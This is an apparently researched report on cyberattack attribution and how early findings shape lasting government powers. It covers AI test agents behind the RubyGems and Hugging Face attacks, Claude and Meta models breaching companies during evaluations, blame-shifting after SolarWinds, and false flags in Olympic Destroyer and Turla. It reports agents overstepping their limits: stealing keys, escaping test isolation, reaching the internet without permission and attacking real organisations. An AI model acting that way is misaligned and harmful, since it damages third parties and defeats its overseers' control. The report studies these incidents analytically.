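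Within days, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The task may have been benign, but the agents had also tried to steal other users' access keys, and one had labeled its own code a "malicious crawler". Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, found no evidence that the thefts succeeded. It also said it could not establish from its own evidence who was behind the packages, so the attribution to OpenAI rests on the researchers' comparison and OpenAI's statement.

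Attribution took four months, even though the packages were available the whole time, because nobody outside OpenAI knew until September about the wiki agents, the most useful comparison. OpenAI had better evidence in its own records. In late July, according to Quartz (2026), the company said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. It may not have discovered the RubyGems flood by then, or it may have considered it less serious. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that shares the report's title, argues that either explanation looks bad, because OpenAI had poor control of its agents if it couldn't find the attack in its logs, and should have told RubyGems if it did find it.

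The delay mattered because RubyGems could block accounts but not the agents inside OpenAI that were using them. The agents came back, publishing five more packages in late May and 83 on June 18. If RubyGems had called OpenAI in May, the company might have examined its tests before the Hugging Face attack in July, although its response to its own warnings in June makes that uncertain.

### Why the first account lasts

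A mistaken account of an attack is fairly easy to correct. Within days of the September report, the press had stopped describing GemStuffer as the work of human hackers. Powers granted in response to an attack are harder to take back, and political scientists who study crises have some explanations for this.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people working on US health and transportation policy, describes three streams that run more or less separately: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood shifts. Major change becomes likely when the three meet, which Kingdon called an open policy window. Windows close quickly, so there is rarely time to design a new proposal. The people who succeed usually have a proposal ready and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

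The early explanation of an AI incident determines which existing proposal looks relevant. An agency that has wanted a larger cyber force for years can present a suspected foreign attack as the reason to fund it. A regulator with a draft rule on AI testing can use the incident this way only if a developer is blamed. By the time investigators reach a better finding, Congress may have already passed the proposal that fit the early explanation and turned to other issues.

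*After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. This shared surprise gives groups outside government a chance to push an issue that officials had ignored. AI incidents often lack that shared surprise. CNA reported in November 2026 that AI companies had disclosed a series of breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers found them. In the RubyGems case, the harm became public in May, but the culprit was not publicly identified until September. By the time that second announcement drew attention to OpenAI, the sign-up page had been working again for almost four months.

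*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, compares 15 crises in which governments and their critics fought over how serious an event was, what had caused it and who should bear the political blame. Officials generally do better if the public accepts an outside cause, while their opponents gain if the cause lies in policy or official neglect. A government that has declined to regulate AI developers therefore has a reason to prefer a foreign culprit, even when its officials are sincere. Fifteen cases can't show how often attempts to assign blame succeed, and the paper offers its argument as the beginnings of a theory.

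Budgets add deadlines. US agencies usually send their spending requests to the White House around September, for a fiscal year that starts more than a year later. An agency that believed GemStuffer was a foreign campaign could have spent the summer writing that into its request, and the correction on September 11 would have arrived just as it was sending the request. Expiring laws add deadlines too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats, was due to lapse in December 2026. What Congress believed about AI attacks that month was likely to influence the terms of any renewal.

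A decision becomes harder to reverse once the money arrives. By then the agency has hired people and signed contracts, and members of Congress may have jobs in their districts to protect. Somebody senior would also have to admit to a mistake. The people who would benefit from a reversal are often scattered and may not know that the original finding was wrong.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 incidents each lead to a new power within days, and that the early reading is wrong in 30% of them. That gives 300 misdirected powers, meaning powers suited to the wrong culprit. If officials later withdraw only 10% of those, 270 remain. In other words, a misdirected power survives in 27% of all cases:

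0.30 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.27

Suppose instead that Congress waits 60 days and better evidence cuts the error rate to 10%. The misdirected share falls to 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. Alternatively, Congress could act at once but make each power expire after a year unless Congress votes to renew it. If it renews 40% of the misdirected powers and 80% of the well-directed ones, the misdirected share is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%.

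| Approach | Misdirected powers that survive, per 1,000 incidents | Well-directed powers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, no expiry | 270 | 700 |
| Wait 60 days, no expiry | 90 | 900 |
| Act at once, with expiry | 120 | 560 |
| Wait 60 days, with expiry | 40 | 720 |

The table makes waiting look better than it is, because it leaves out any harm done during the 60 days. Its figures also hold only if Congress would still act after two months, when the chance to do so may have passed. Expiry has a drawback too, since it ends 140 powers that suited the real culprit, as the third row shows.

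The 30% figure is a guess. Two of the six real cases above began with a mistaken public reading. These were GemStuffer and NotPetya, which many people first took for ordinary criminal ransomware. But a handful of famous incidents is not enough to calculate an error rate. The 10% withdrawal rate is also a guess, and it could easily be too high for AI incidents if developers never disclose the evidence that would prove the first reading wrong.

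The result depends heavily on how carefully Congress reviews powers before renewing them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after a short extension, it made 14 of the 16 permanent. This suggests how a legislature may treat an expiry date, although these powers weren't misdirected, because the government had blamed the right people for the attacks. At that renewal rate, the misdirected share in the example would be 0.30 × 0.875, or about 26%, only slightly below the 30% expected with no expiry date.

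### Acting before anyone knows

Waiting for certainty about who is responsible would be a bad rule for the first hours of an attack. On the day WannaCry appeared, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to be a switch that stopped most of the spread. He did not know who had written WannaCry. In the SolarWinds case, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software on the day the campaign became public, 23 days before the government pointed to Russia. RubyGems was also right to close its sign-ups while it still thought the attackers were human.

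OpenAI's experience shows the danger of doing too little. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before the June 27 alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The staff who received the June alert still let the test continue. They knew whose agents these were, so attribution wasn't the obstacle. They could have stopped the test before working out how important the alert was.

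These examples support containing an incident quickly, but not granting lasting power quickly. Disconnecting a server or canceling a stolen key does the same good whether the intruder is a spy, a thief or a runaway test, while a larger budget for Cyber Command makes sense only for some culprits. Agencies can use the powers they already have to contain the incident, and Congress can usually wait for better evidence before deciding whether to grant lasting power.

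The distinction no longer holds when those powers aren't enough. Suppose an unknown party's agents are moving through several hospitals' networks, and the only way to stop them is to make AI companies search their logs and cut off the accounts involved. If no agency can order that, waiting to identify the culprit leaves the agents running, and the culprit may never be identified without the search.

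A temporary power is probably the best answer. Congress could let one named agency order such searches for 90 days, limited to the incident, and require it to delete unrelated customer data. To keep the power longer, the agency would have to publish its current finding about who was responsible, state its level of confidence, and explain why that finding justified the power. If the finding had changed, Congress would have to vote again rather than extend the old text. Secret evidence would make this harder, and an agency could still drag out an investigation to keep its authority. But the agency would have to defend its first guess while people still remembered the incident.

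## Shifting blame and planting false evidence

The first account of GemStuffer was an honest mistake. Other accounts are wrong, or at least lopsided, because somebody wants them that way. After an incident, the companies and officials involved often steer attention toward the cause that embarrasses them least. This is usually legal, and often they don't have to say anything untrue. An attacker can go further and fabricate evidence to mislead investigators. Fabrication takes more skill, and the best-known examples involve hackers linked to Russia.

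### How officials avoid blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats or pass the decision to somebody else. Some even give up power over a decision that could have made them popular. By the same logic, an agency may not want the authority it could gain after an AI incident, because it would then be blamed for the next one.

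Hood's *The Blame Game* sorts tactics for avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational tactics change the story, through excuses or a change of subject. Agency tactics move formal responsibility elsewhere, for example to a contractor or an independent board. Policy tactics replace judgment with fixed procedures, so that an official can claim to have followed the rules. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) points out that agency and policy tactics must be in place before anything goes wrong. Once the newspapers have the story, officials mostly have to rely on explanations. The paper predicts that they will first deny that there is a problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, and finally admit both.

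The researchers tested this on about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British exam failures. In one, the Scottish Qualifications Authority, a government agency, failed to produce complete results for school-leavers in 2000. At the start of August it told the Scottish government that about 4,000 candidates had missing results. On August 9 it issued a press release claiming that it had delivered the results successfully, but said at a press conference the same day that 1,200 candidates' results were missing. By August 20 the number of pupils with inaccurate or incomplete results had reached about 16,700. The chief executive had already resigned, and ten days later the head of operations had been suspended.

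Ministers in both cases took two to three weeks to admit the problem and their own responsibility. The cases fit the theory only loosely, because officials did not begin with a flat denial and new rounds of blame followed the resignations. The researchers also doubted that handing a task to a separate agency protects ministers when something goes wrong. In the English case, from 2002, the education secretary resigned even though the dispute was about the exam boards' grading.

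Deflecting blame can also backfire. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here*, studied how the public judges elected leaders who claim or deflect responsibility for a crisis. According to a summary by PoliSciData, people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility, in both simplified and real-world scenarios. Accepting responsibility is harder for a company, because a plaintiff can quote its admission in court.

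### The SolarWinds intern

In 2019 an independent researcher, Vinoth Kumar, warned SolarWinds that the password to one of its file servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly visible online. He had used it to log in and upload files. The company fixed the problem in November 2019, but KION's *Former SolarWinds CEO blames intern for ‘solarwinds123’ password leak* reports that the password had been exposed since at least June 2018.

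Members of Congress asked about the password on February 26, 2021, about two months after the spying campaign became public. Kevin Thompson, the former chief executive, called it "a mistake that an intern made". His successor, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, testified that he believed an intern had used the password on a server in 2017. Neither man explained why the company's systems had accepted such a password.

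This fits the middle stage of the retreat. The executives admitted a problem and blamed the most junior person available. Even if the intern did what they described, other people had let the company use a weak password and failed to notice it for more than a year. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight and Homeland Security Committees Discussed Next Steps* (2021) records that Representative Rashida Tlaib also cited former employees who had "viewed a major breach as inevitable", which an intern's mistake could not explain.

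Lawmakers and executives spent part of the hearing on a foreign spying campaign arguing about the leaked password. At the time, SolarWinds was still investigating stolen credentials as one of three possible ways the attackers got in. SC Media's *SolarWinds CEO expresses regret for ‘blame the intern’ defense* reports that outside forensic examiners later found that the leak had probably played no role. Ramakrishna said later in 2021 that blaming the intern was "not appropriate".

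Ramakrishna's other defense was stronger. When a nation state attacks a company, he said, no single person can stop it or take full responsibility. That is reasonable, and it also suited SolarWinds, because a powerful foreign attacker makes poor security look less important. In the hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he warned that fear of lawsuits and of "victimizing the victim itself" keeps companies from disclosing breaches. He had a point there too, because if the first company to speak always takes the blame, others will probably wait longer to report.

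### How AI developers explained their test breaches

OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack could support two different accounts of what happened. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the company disclosed testing the models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and said they went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the emphasis on the models. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in an article published by The Korea Times. In his view, talk of an AI acting on its own treats software as a person and deflects some criticism from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, instead stressed in the same article that the agent seemed to have carried out the hack "all by itself".

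Cools was right about the safeguards, as OpenAI had already acknowledged. But he also claimed that the system had followed specific instructions, when the agents had gone well beyond the single flaw they were allowed to exploit. Their disobedience is still a poor excuse for the company, because developers isolate such tests in case an agent does something its instructions don't cover, and OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in June.

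Emphasizing an uncontrollable model supports calls for new powers over AI, while emphasizing staff decisions suits officials who already have powers over companies. A group of those officials, Republican state attorneys general, quickly asked OpenAI to preserve documents related to the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside company's evaluation environment and then broke into a real organization's systems. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, a "configuration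 error", whereas Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Calling the incidents a breakout implies that the models defeated a barrier, whereas calling them a configuration error implies that a person left it open. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. If so, the incidents look more like careless testing than models defying their operator. But the evidence for what the models assumed presumably comes from transcripts that Anthropic holds.

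Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is close to a full admission, although "as if" leaves room for its testing partner to share the blame. The company found all three cases within about a day of starting its review on July 23 and notified the victims on July 27. The earliest breach dated to April, and the speed of the review shows that Anthropic could easily have found it sooner.

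*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". Irregular replied that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox. Hood argues that trading blame can sometimes help to establish who was responsible. It did so here, because Irregular, in defending itself, told the public that breaches at two competing companies had the same kind of cause.

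Even so, the misconfiguration explains only how Meta's model could reach another company, not why the model exploited a security flaw there or why nobody stopped it. Meta had also chosen the tester and supplied the model.

Outside testers can bring expertise and some independence, so it would be unfair to conclude that Meta hired Irregular to have someone to blame. In *The Blame Game*, a review of Hood's book, Boerbaitz writes that handing work to a separate body can make an organization more effective and also shield its leaders from blame, and that outsiders can rarely prove which the leaders wanted.

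### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

Nobody in those cases is known to have fabricated evidence, but the people who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, did. On February 9, the day of the opening ceremony, destructive malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer hit computers used for the Games. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* recounts that within a few days researchers had found features in the malware that they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea.

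The best clue pointed to North Korea. Common programming tools leave a hidden record in a finished program that gives some indication of how it was built. SecurityWeek reports that the record in Olympic Destroyer was a 100% match with known components from Lazarus, the North Korean group behind WannaCry. It appeared in no other file in the database of Kaspersky, a Russian security firm.

Kaspersky's researchers then visited an affected site in South Korea. The intrusion did not fit Lazarus's usual methods, and the researchers had doubts about the motive, so они rechecked each feature of the fingerprint by hand. They found that the record did not match the code it was supposed to describe, and concluded that somebody had deliberately copied it from a Lazarus program. One of the researchers, Vitaly Kamluk, thought the attackers had expected investigators to find the record and had counted on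 forgery being hard to prove.

The mistake came from treating a detail that an attacker could copy as proof of who wrote the code. Some analysts had been more careful. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the odd mixture of code might be a false flag, an operation meant to make investigators blame someone else. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a networking company, noted that hackers, like other programmers, also share code for ordinary reasons. Two programs may therefore look alike because of a common source, a deliberate trick or a shared author.

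Kaspersky could show that the clue pointing to North Korea was false, but not which of the other suspects had planted it. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

### Turla and the borrowed Iranian tools

Turla is a hacking group that researchers widely associate with Russia. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that Turla was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019, the British center and the US National Security Agency corrected that account, reporting that the tools were "very likely Iranian in origin" and that the people behind them were almost certainly unaware that Turla was using them (NSA, 2019).

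Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' systems. It took victim lists, passwords, and recordings of the operators' keystrokes, and used the Iranians' control servers to send its own software to their victims. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) notes that Turla could also get the code it needed to build its own "Iranian" tools. An investigator who found one of these tools on a government computer in the Middle East could have correctly identified the tool's maker and still blamed the wrong country for the break-in.

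The two agencies worked this out by comparing many victims. On some machines, the tool had been installed from an internet address linked to Iranian hackers and accessed later from addresses linked to Turla. On others, Turla had installed the tool itself, on machines it already controlled. The agencies also recovered a log showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian back door. If Turla had been working with the Iranians, it would probably have known where the back doors were.

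According to the advisory, Turla used the tools and access for its own intelligence needs. The advisory doesn't call this a false flag. Hiding behind Iran may have been a goal or just a side benefit. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which, but the effect on a careless investigator would have been the same.

In both cases, evidence from the victims' machines corrected a conclusion based on the software. A group can copy or steal a program, but faking a consistent history of connections across many victims is harder, partly because the forger may not know about some of them.

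### What AI changes

Language models probably make some kinds of forgery cheaper. A model can write fluently in a language its user doesn't speak, and it can imitate the habits of a particular programmer. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that investigators think there is a 40% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. They then find the group's fingerprint, which appears in 90% of its real attacks. If *f* is the chance that somebody else's attack would carry the same fingerprint, the probability that the group is guilty becomes:

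(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × *f*)

When copying is difficult and *f* is 1%, the probability is about 98%. If easier copying raises *f* to 20%, the probability falls to 75%, and at 50% it is about 55%. The fingerprint matches equally well in all three cases, so investigators have to estimate how often other attackers would copy it, and they rarely have good data on that.

Style can mislead analysts even when nobody is forging anything. The GemStuffer code looked like the work of a skilled person, but OpenAI's agents had written it. Shared models also remove differences between attackers. If a spy agency and a criminal gang both run ARTEX with the same DeepSeek model, their code and phishing emails may look much alike, and an analyst could mistake one group for the other.

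AI helps a forger less with faking the kind of evidence that exposed the two older deceptions. Better prose does not give a forger access to Iranian servers or a believable record of connections going back months. An agent that is good at breaking into networks might get that access, but Turla did so in the 2010s without one. A forger who uses a hosted model also leaves a transcript with the company that runs it. The transcript helps investigators only if they can find the right company, and the spoofed commands at OpenAI show that transcripts can be false too.

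The incidents of 2026 have also made a runaway AI test a believable explanation for an attack, so attackers can now hope that investigators will blame one. A foreign intelligence service that left labels like the "oai" found in the RubyGems packages might mislead investigators into pursuing an American AI company for weeks. A developer whose agent caused damage could also falsely claim that outsiders had hijacked it.

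There was no known false flag in the RubyGems, Hugging Face, Anthropic or Meta cases, and in each the developer accepted that the models were its own. For now, concern about AI-enabled false flags seems to rest more on what the tools could do than on a confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful false flag would be recorded as an ordinary attribution.

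### Who gains from a false finding

The real culprit benefits from almost any mistake. Other people and institutions may benefit as well, depending on who gets the blame.

| False finding | Others who could gain |
|---|---|
| A foreign government did it | Military and intelligence agencies that want money or authority; a company with poor security |
| A criminal gang did it | Police and approved contractors; a government that secretly directed the attack |
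| The developer was careless | Regulators with a rule ready to propose; the developer's competitors |
| The model acted on its own | The developer; supporters of a new agency for AI |
| An intern or contractor made a mistake | Senior managers |

Most of the people in the right-hand column would have had nothing to do with the false finding. Cyber Command might receive more money after a mistaken accusation against a foreign army, but that would not show that anyone there had shaped the accusation. Accurate findings also benefit some people. The conclusion that Russian spies had broken into SolarWinds was convenient for the company's managers, and the US government still stands by it.

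Motive is also easy to exploit, since a competent forger will choose a suspect with a believable reason to attack. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* notes that people suspected Russia at first because of the doping ban on its athletes. They turned out to be right, but anyone who wanted to frame Russia could have relied on the same grievance. Kaspersky made better use of motive. Doubts about why North Korea would attack the Games helped persuade its researchers to look again, and they then proved the forgery from the mismatch between the record and the code.

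If the NSA blamed a foreign state for an AI incident and received new powers a month later, critics would have good reason to examine the finding. But to show that the agency had slanted it, they would need more specific evidence, such as an earlier draft that expressed less confidence, an analyst's objection that was removed from the final version, or a victim's log that contradicted the published account.

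## Blaming a foreign military after NotPetya

US Cyber Command gained considerable power in the 14 months after NotPetya, the destructive malware that Washington blamed on the Russian military. The command became a full combatant command, and Congress and the president made it easier for it to hack foreign networks. Few people outside Russia dispute that the Russian military was responsible, so the case is a fairly good test of whether blaming a foreign military leads a government to strengthen its own. The dates suggest that the blame mattered less than one might expect.

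### The attack and its cost

The attackers behind NotPetya took over the update servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes, and sent the malware to its customers on June 27, 2017. The malware collected passwords on each infected machine and used them to log in to others. It also exploited a Microsoft flaw that had become public through a leak of NSA tools (Council on Foreign Relations, 2018). It then scrambled the machine's disk and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the attackers had no working way to restore the files.

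A multinational company with one office in Ukraine could lose computers worldwide. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. It also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably counts infected machines rather than money, since the largest losses companies reported were elsewhere. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospitals lost their cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

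The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that former homeland security adviser Thomas Bossert confirmed to WIRED (passage reproduced by the blogger Xanni, 2018). The White House didn't publish a method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* gives a figure of $1.2 billion, which the security firm Cybereason reached by adding up losses companies had reported by late 2017.

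Six large victims later reported losses of about $2.3 billion in total, including $870 million at the drug company Merck and $400 million at FedEx. The other $7.7 billion of the $10 billion estimate would have to come from Ukraine, smaller companies and companies that never reported a loss. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it. The estimate came from a government that had already called NotPetya the costliest cyberattack in history, so it isn't independent support for that claim.

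### From a secret assessment to an indictment

In January 2018, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence in November 2017 that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had created NotPetya. On February 15, a British minister, Tariq Ahmad, publicly blamed "the Russian government, specifically the Russian military," in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. The United States followed within hours, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark made similar accusations.

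Only the White House promised "international consequences". When reporters asked what these would be, an official answered, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too (Fortune, 2018). This is weak evidence of innocence, because NotPetya spread by itself and could easily have reached those computers even if Russia had released it.

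In March, the Treasury Department sanctioned five Russian organizations and 19 people over NotPetya, election interference and other hacking. One of the organizations was the GRU, which the Obama administration had already sanctioned in December 2016.

Detailed public accusations against named officers came much later, in October 2020, when a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, four of them developed parts of NotPetya. Prosecutors said that three victims alone, including Heritage Valley, lost nearly $1 billion combined. The charges remain unproven, and a trial is unlikely because Russia doesn't extradite its citizens.

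Congress passed the main laws on military hacking in the summer of 2018, more than two years before the indictment. Any member who relied on the NotPetya finding had to trust the intelligence agencies.

### What Cyber Command gained

There were four main changes, and only one of them clearly required a finding against a particular country.

| Change | Date | Effect | Did it require a named culprit? |
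|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation to a unified combatant command | Ordered August 2017, completed May 2018 | Cyber Command no longer answered to Strategic Command | No |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) | 2018 | The president could let the defense secretary approve some operations | The text is secret |
| Section 1632 of the 2019 defense authorization act | August 2018 | Secret military hacking no longer risked falling under the covert action rules | No |
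| Section 1642 of the same act | August 2018 | Congress backed operations against foreign attack campaigns | Yes: Russia, China, North Korea or Iran |

The elevation gave the command more control over its own affairs. A Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* notes that the command's powers over budgets, purchasing and personnel are generally broader than those of some other combatant commands and resemble those of a military department.

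NSPM-13 changed who has to approve an operation. Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, wrote in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. This may have been the most useful change in practice, since a chance to disrupt a hacker's server can disappear while officials wait for the president. It was also the hardest to examine, because Congress had to wait more than 17 months to see the memorandum, according to MeriTalk.

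Section 1632 dealt with an old argument among government lawyers over whether hacking could count as a "traditional military activity." When the United States wants to hide its role in an operation abroad, the president normally has to sign a written finding and inform the congressional intelligence committees, but traditional military activities are exempt. The law professor Robert Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, traces Congress's public concern about the question to 2011. Lawmakers complained in 2018 that the dispute had limited the Pentagon to proposing operations it could carry out openly.

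The section settled the matter by defining clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. The president or the defense secretary must still authorize them, and the defense committees must receive written notice within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. According to The Washington Times (2018), the White House said it "strongly supports" the change, although it objected to other parts of the bill.

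### The finding that section 1642 requires

Section 1642 ties military authority to attribution. The "National Command Authority", meaning the president and the defense secretary, must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. They may then have Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to stop the attacks and discourage new ones.

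Section 1642 sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the president to announce the finding or provide for court review. It also doesn't define how involved a government must be to count as "conducting" a campaign. International law makes it hard to blame a state for a gang's acts, but the section leaves that judgment to the president and the defense secretary. The main check is that the defense secretary must report to Congress at least quarterly in any year when Cyber Command uses the power.

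How much section 1642 added is debatable. Ney set out the executive branch's position that the Constitution already lets the president order military cyber operations to defend the country, even some that amount to a use of force. Chesney calls section 1642 a "belt-and-suspenders" provision. It removes doubt about operations against the four countries without making other operations illegal. This is still a gain, because lawyers who doubt an operation's legality can delay it, and a commander may be more willing to act with Congress's explicit support.

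In 2022 Congress passed a broader provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It applies when the president finds that any "foreign power" is conducting a campaign of attacks against the government or critical infrastructure. The term legally covers foreign governments, the groups they direct and control, and international terrorist groups, among others, but not ordinary extortion gangs. The president therefore still has to blame a foreign power, but it no longer has to be one of the four named countries.

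NotPetya would not have fit section 1642 well. It was a single release of malware aimed at Ukraine, and the American companies it hit were not the targets. Government lawyers might have treated it as part of a longer Russian campaign, but they would have had to show that the campaign targeted the United States. If Congress had designed the section around NotPetya, the section would probably have covered reckless attacks on other countries that spread to American networks, but the only example it gives is interference in American elections.

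### Did the finding cause the expansion?

Cyber Command's elevation to a unified combatant command fails the before-and-after test. Congress authorized it in December 2016, six months before NotPetya, as the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* notes. FCW's *Trump elevates CyberCom to combatant command status* (2017) reports that military leaders had submitted a plan by April 2017. The president's order, published as the White House's *Elevation of U.S. Cyber Command to a Unified Combatant Command* (2017), is dated August 15, seven weeks after the attack but six months before the public accusation. Reuters' *Trump Makes Major Change to U.S. Cyber Weapons Effort* (2017) connected the decision to a push for better ways to interfere with the military programs of adversaries such as North Korea.

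Section 1632 amended a 2015 law that already required the defense secretary to prepare operations in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power.

Section 1642 is a better candidate, because it came after the accusation and began as a Senate proposal directed only at Russia. But in the explanation that accompanied the final text, in U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the negotiators justified the section by criticizing the administration's "passivity" toward Russian information operations meant to undermine democracy, and didn't mention NotPetya. They also added China, North Korea and Iran to it, and removed an explicit authorization of surveillance.

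*Lawmakers* (2018), a Military.com article, notes that the final language appeared a week after President Trump met Vladimir Putin in Helsinki. Members of both parties had criticized Trump for not confronting Putin over the 2016 election. The meeting may have made the section politically harder to drop, but it can't have produced the idea, since the Senate had passed its version in June.

Military doctrine was changing too. In spring 2018 General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, published a plan to confront hackers "as close as possible to the origin" instead of waiting inside American networks. The Pentagon calls this "defend forward". Scholars who had worked with the military had already argued for constant engagement in 2017, because they thought the threat of later punishment did little to deter routine hacking. NotPetya fit their argument, but so did years of earlier Russian,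 Chinese and North Korean hacking. During the 2018 midterm elections, one of the first publicly known operations under this approach disrupted the networks of a Russian propaganda company.

Congress had also been pressing for a tougher policy before the public accusation. A December 2017 law required the president to produce a national policy on cyber warfare, including ways to penalize attackers. The law withheld 40 percent of the funding for some of the Pentagon's support for White House communications until he reported back.

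There are two reasons not to dismiss NotPetya entirely. Members of the defense and intelligence committees may have seen the CIA's assessment in late 2017, so the date of the public statement may be the wrong one to test. NotPetya was also hard to separate from Russian election interference. The GRU carried out both, and one of the six officers indicted in 2020 already faced charges over hacking related to the 2016 election. A senator who voted for a stronger response to Russian hacking may have had both in mind.

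The finding that a foreign military was behind NotPetya contributed to the March 2018 sanctions, and it gave supporters of a more aggressive military an expensive example to cite. But Congress would probably have passed section 1642, perhaps in the same words, even if investigators had blamed an extortion gang. The political anger behind the section came from election interference, and military doctrine already called for the authority it granted.

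The gains have lasted, whatever caused them. The statute still names the four countries, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists a provision in the latest defense act that bars using funds to change the authorities of Cyber Command's commander.

### Who paid for the damage

The finding had a more direct effect on a dispute between private companies and their insurers. Many companies' property insurance covered damage to computers and data but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war. The insurers would have to pay if NotPetya was an ordinary crime, but might not if it was a warlike act by Russia.

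Mondelez, which makes Oreo cookies, claimed more than $100 million from Zurich American Insurance. Zurich refused to pay in June 2018, less than four months after the governments blamed Russia, and Mondelez sued in Illinois. To win, Zurich would have had to prove that the exclusion applied, although much of the evidence against Russia was secret. The companies settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so the case set no precedent.

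Merck's case went further. The company claimed $1.4 billion, well above the losses it had reported earlier. In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled that the exclusion didn't apply. He reasoned that insurers had used much the same wording for years, knew that governments were hacking companies, and had not warned customers that the exclusion covered such attacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on an accounting software company, whether or not a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

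The New Jersey courts therefore didn't have to decide whether Russia was responsible, and the insurers lost even on the assumption that it was. When a government blames a foreign army, however strongly, that doesn't by itself change what a private contract means.

Insurers responded by changing the contracts. From March 31, 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that significantly impair a country's ability to function. The policies must also explain how the insurer and the policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible.

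Under model clauses that the Lloyd's Market Association published in 2021, attribution depends mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state. Until it does, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible and withhold payment. If the government takes too long or makes no finding, the insurer has to prove state responsibility with other evidence. The association later offered versions without these attribution rules, and one of them restores cover for computers outside the country that suffered the severe disruption. A company in Merck's position might still be paid under that version.

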